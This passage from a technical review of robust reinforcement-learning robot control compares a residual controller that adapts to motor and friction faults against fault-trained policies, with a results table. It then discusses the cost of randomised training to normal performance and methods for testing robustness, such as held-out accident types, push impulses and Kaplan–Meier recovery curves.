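A controller could instead adjust after the fault, without having practised it. Jayasinghe and colleagues did this with a residual controller, which adds a small correction to the actions of a finished policy. The finished policy itself never changes. For the walking and running robots, the method works as follows:

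1. Before deployment, the program records the joint positions and speeds of a healthy robot over its stride.
2. During operation, it compares each joint with the recording at the same point of the stride. The error is r = ė + Λe, where e is the error in position, ė is the error in speed and Λ sets their balance.
3. A simple network calculates the correction. At every step, its weights change in proportion to r.
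4. A supervising program strengthens the correction if the average reward stays low and lets it fade otherwise.

The experiments tested lasting faults on robots simulated with Gymnasium. Some faults cut every motor command to between 40 and 90 per cent of its intended value or added a constant error to it. Others raised body mass by 20 to 60 per cent, multiplied the joints' resistance to movement by 1.2 to 2.2, or set ground friction to between 0.1 and 2 times normal.

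One rival policy trained on random faults in 80 per cent of its episodes. Another also had a network that identified the type and severity of the fault. Both rivals trained on the fault types and severities used in the main tests, while the residual controller had seen none of them. The table gives the average return over 30 runs with one moderate fault of each kind:

| Robot and fault | Original policy | Trained on faults | Trained on faults, with identification | Original policy with residual controller |
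|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah, stiff joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, high friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Ant, weak motors | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant, stiff joints | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Ant, high friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
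| Humanoid, stiff joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, high friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The residual controller beat the plain fault-trained policy in all nine cases, and in three of them the fault-trained policy did worse than the original policy. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. For the humanoid with weak motors, the lead of 2,361 points is about one and a half times its standard error. Two other correction methods each scored best in one of the Ant tests. The residual controller did worse than the original policy alone under some of the most severe faults on Ant and Humanoid.

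The plain fault-trained policy could not identify which fault it faced, so these results do not show that rehearsal is useless. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested a better form of rehearsal in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*. Their policies trained with random joints weakened to 70, 50, 30 or 0 per cent of normal strength, while a network estimated each joint's remaining strength from the last ten steps.

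Fault practice and adaptation worked much better together. With weakened joints on flat ground, the two-legged robot Cassie earned an average return of 14.9 without fault practice, 16.9 with practice alone and 52.1 with both practice and the estimates. In a separate test, the system kept only 70 per cent of its performance without the simulated faults and 75 per cent when the policy did not receive the estimates.

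Adaptation also takes time, because the residual controller waits 200 steps, or 3 seconds on the simulated humanoid, before it starts learning. A falling robot would be on the floor by then, and a correction that pulls its joints back towards a walking stride would not get it up. The supervising program also needs the task reward, which may be hard to measure outside a simulator. The method suits a machine that is weakened but still running. Manoeuvres very different from walking, such as crawling out from under a table, have to be learned beforehand. Jayasinghe and colleagues measured return, not recovery time, and like Zhang, Wang and Zuo, they worked only in simulation.

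### The cost to normal performance

Training on severe disturbances can make a policy too cautious in ordinary conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained across very different conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them, even when the robot is working normally.

In an invented example, a long stride earns 1.5 points on a dry floor but loses 5 on a slippery one, while a short stride earns 1 point on either. A policy that can't distinguish the floors should take long strides only if fewer than one floor in 13 is slippery. If the designer makes half of the training floors slippery, this policy will learn to take short strides everywhere. A policy that can identify the floor from the robot's recent movements can take long strides on dry floors and short ones on slippery floors.

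Cha and colleagues note that the designer has to choose a range of randomisation that balances performance against generalisation. In Spraggett's tests, the shared policy's success rate on the Wolfgang robot was about 20 percentage points lower than that of a policy trained on Wolfgang alone. But on NUGUS, the tallest robot, the shared policy did 61 points better than a policy trained on NUGUS alone, which hardly learned to get up.

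Other evidence suggests that training for varied conditions or falls does little or no harm to performance. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained and tested a policy in a simulator without randomisation. It averaged 2.41 metres per second, compared with 2.58 and 2.74 for two policies trained with randomisation, and its survival rate was similar. On the real bicycle, the policy trained without randomisation vibrated and fell at once. The martial-arts humanoid in KungfuAthleteBot also copied movements about as accurately with fall training as without it, though it needed far more training.

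Turrisi and colleagues found that a robot with healthy legs walked about as well under a network with a specialised part for each fault as under a single general network. Both networks had trained on faults, so the comparison doesn't show whether fault training itself makes walking with healthy legs worse.

Introducing disturbances later in training can limit the harm to normal performance. *HuMBLE* kept the ground flat for the first half of the main training phase, so that the robot could learn a natural walk before it had to cope with bumps. The residual controller avoids most of this harm by staying almost inactive while the robot is healthy. On HalfCheetah, it changed the normal return by less than 0.5 per cent.

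### Testing for brittleness

A test on new examples of familiar accidents can miss brittleness, so the designer should hold out whole types of accident from training. A humanoid that trains under plates could face a ladder in the test, and a grid controller that trains on short circuits could face the loss of a generator. If the designer changes the training because of the results, that type is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one. The learned failure searches described earlier help find hard cases, but only among accidents that the simulator can produce.

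Tests should also include accidents more severe than those in training. In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) trained a simulated G1 to keep its balance after pushes of 50 to 200 newtons. In tests, its success rate fell gradually, from 100 per cent at up to 100 newtons to 79 per cent at 200 and 68 per cent at both 250 and 300.

Force alone may be the wrong measure, because the pushes also differ in duration. Liu describes training pushes that last one control step, or 0.02 seconds, and test pushes that last 0.1 seconds. The strongest training push, at 200 newtons, would then deliver an impulse of 200 × 0.02 = 4 newton-seconds, and the weakest test push, at 50 newtons, would deliver 50 × 0.1 = 5. If both durations are exact, the impulse of every test push was outside the training range.

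A test that sounds harder may be easier. With a push of 150 newtons, Liu's robot succeeded in 93.5 per cent of trials under normal conditions and in 75.5 per cent with a heavier upper body. With the extra weight, a slippery floor and a delay combined, it succeeded in 99 per cent. Near walls it never failed, even at 300 newtons, perhaps because the walls held it up. Running a simple controller through the same tests would show how difficult each one is.

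Simulated tests are useful only if they predict real results. Aljalbout and colleagues describe checking this by running several policies in simulation and in reality, then correlating their scores. A correlation near 1 means that the policies that do best in simulation also tend to do best in reality, while one near 0 means that the simulated ranking doesn't predict the real one. Small real tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. The G1 recovered in all 20 attempts on the open floor, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent.

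A single graph can show both how many robots fail to recover and how long the others take. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* reports 79 real runs with Kaplan–Meier curves, which plot the estimated share of runs without a fall against the distance driven. The estimate can include runs that end without a fall. For recovery, the same kind of curve would plot the share of robots still down against time. If seven out of ten robots stand up within 3 seconds and the others never do, the curve levels off at 30 per cent.

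The method assumes that an interrupted attempt would have continued like the others. That is unlikely when the robot's own protection system stops the attempt, as in some of ReLoco's kick tests, so such attempts should count as failures in the curve.
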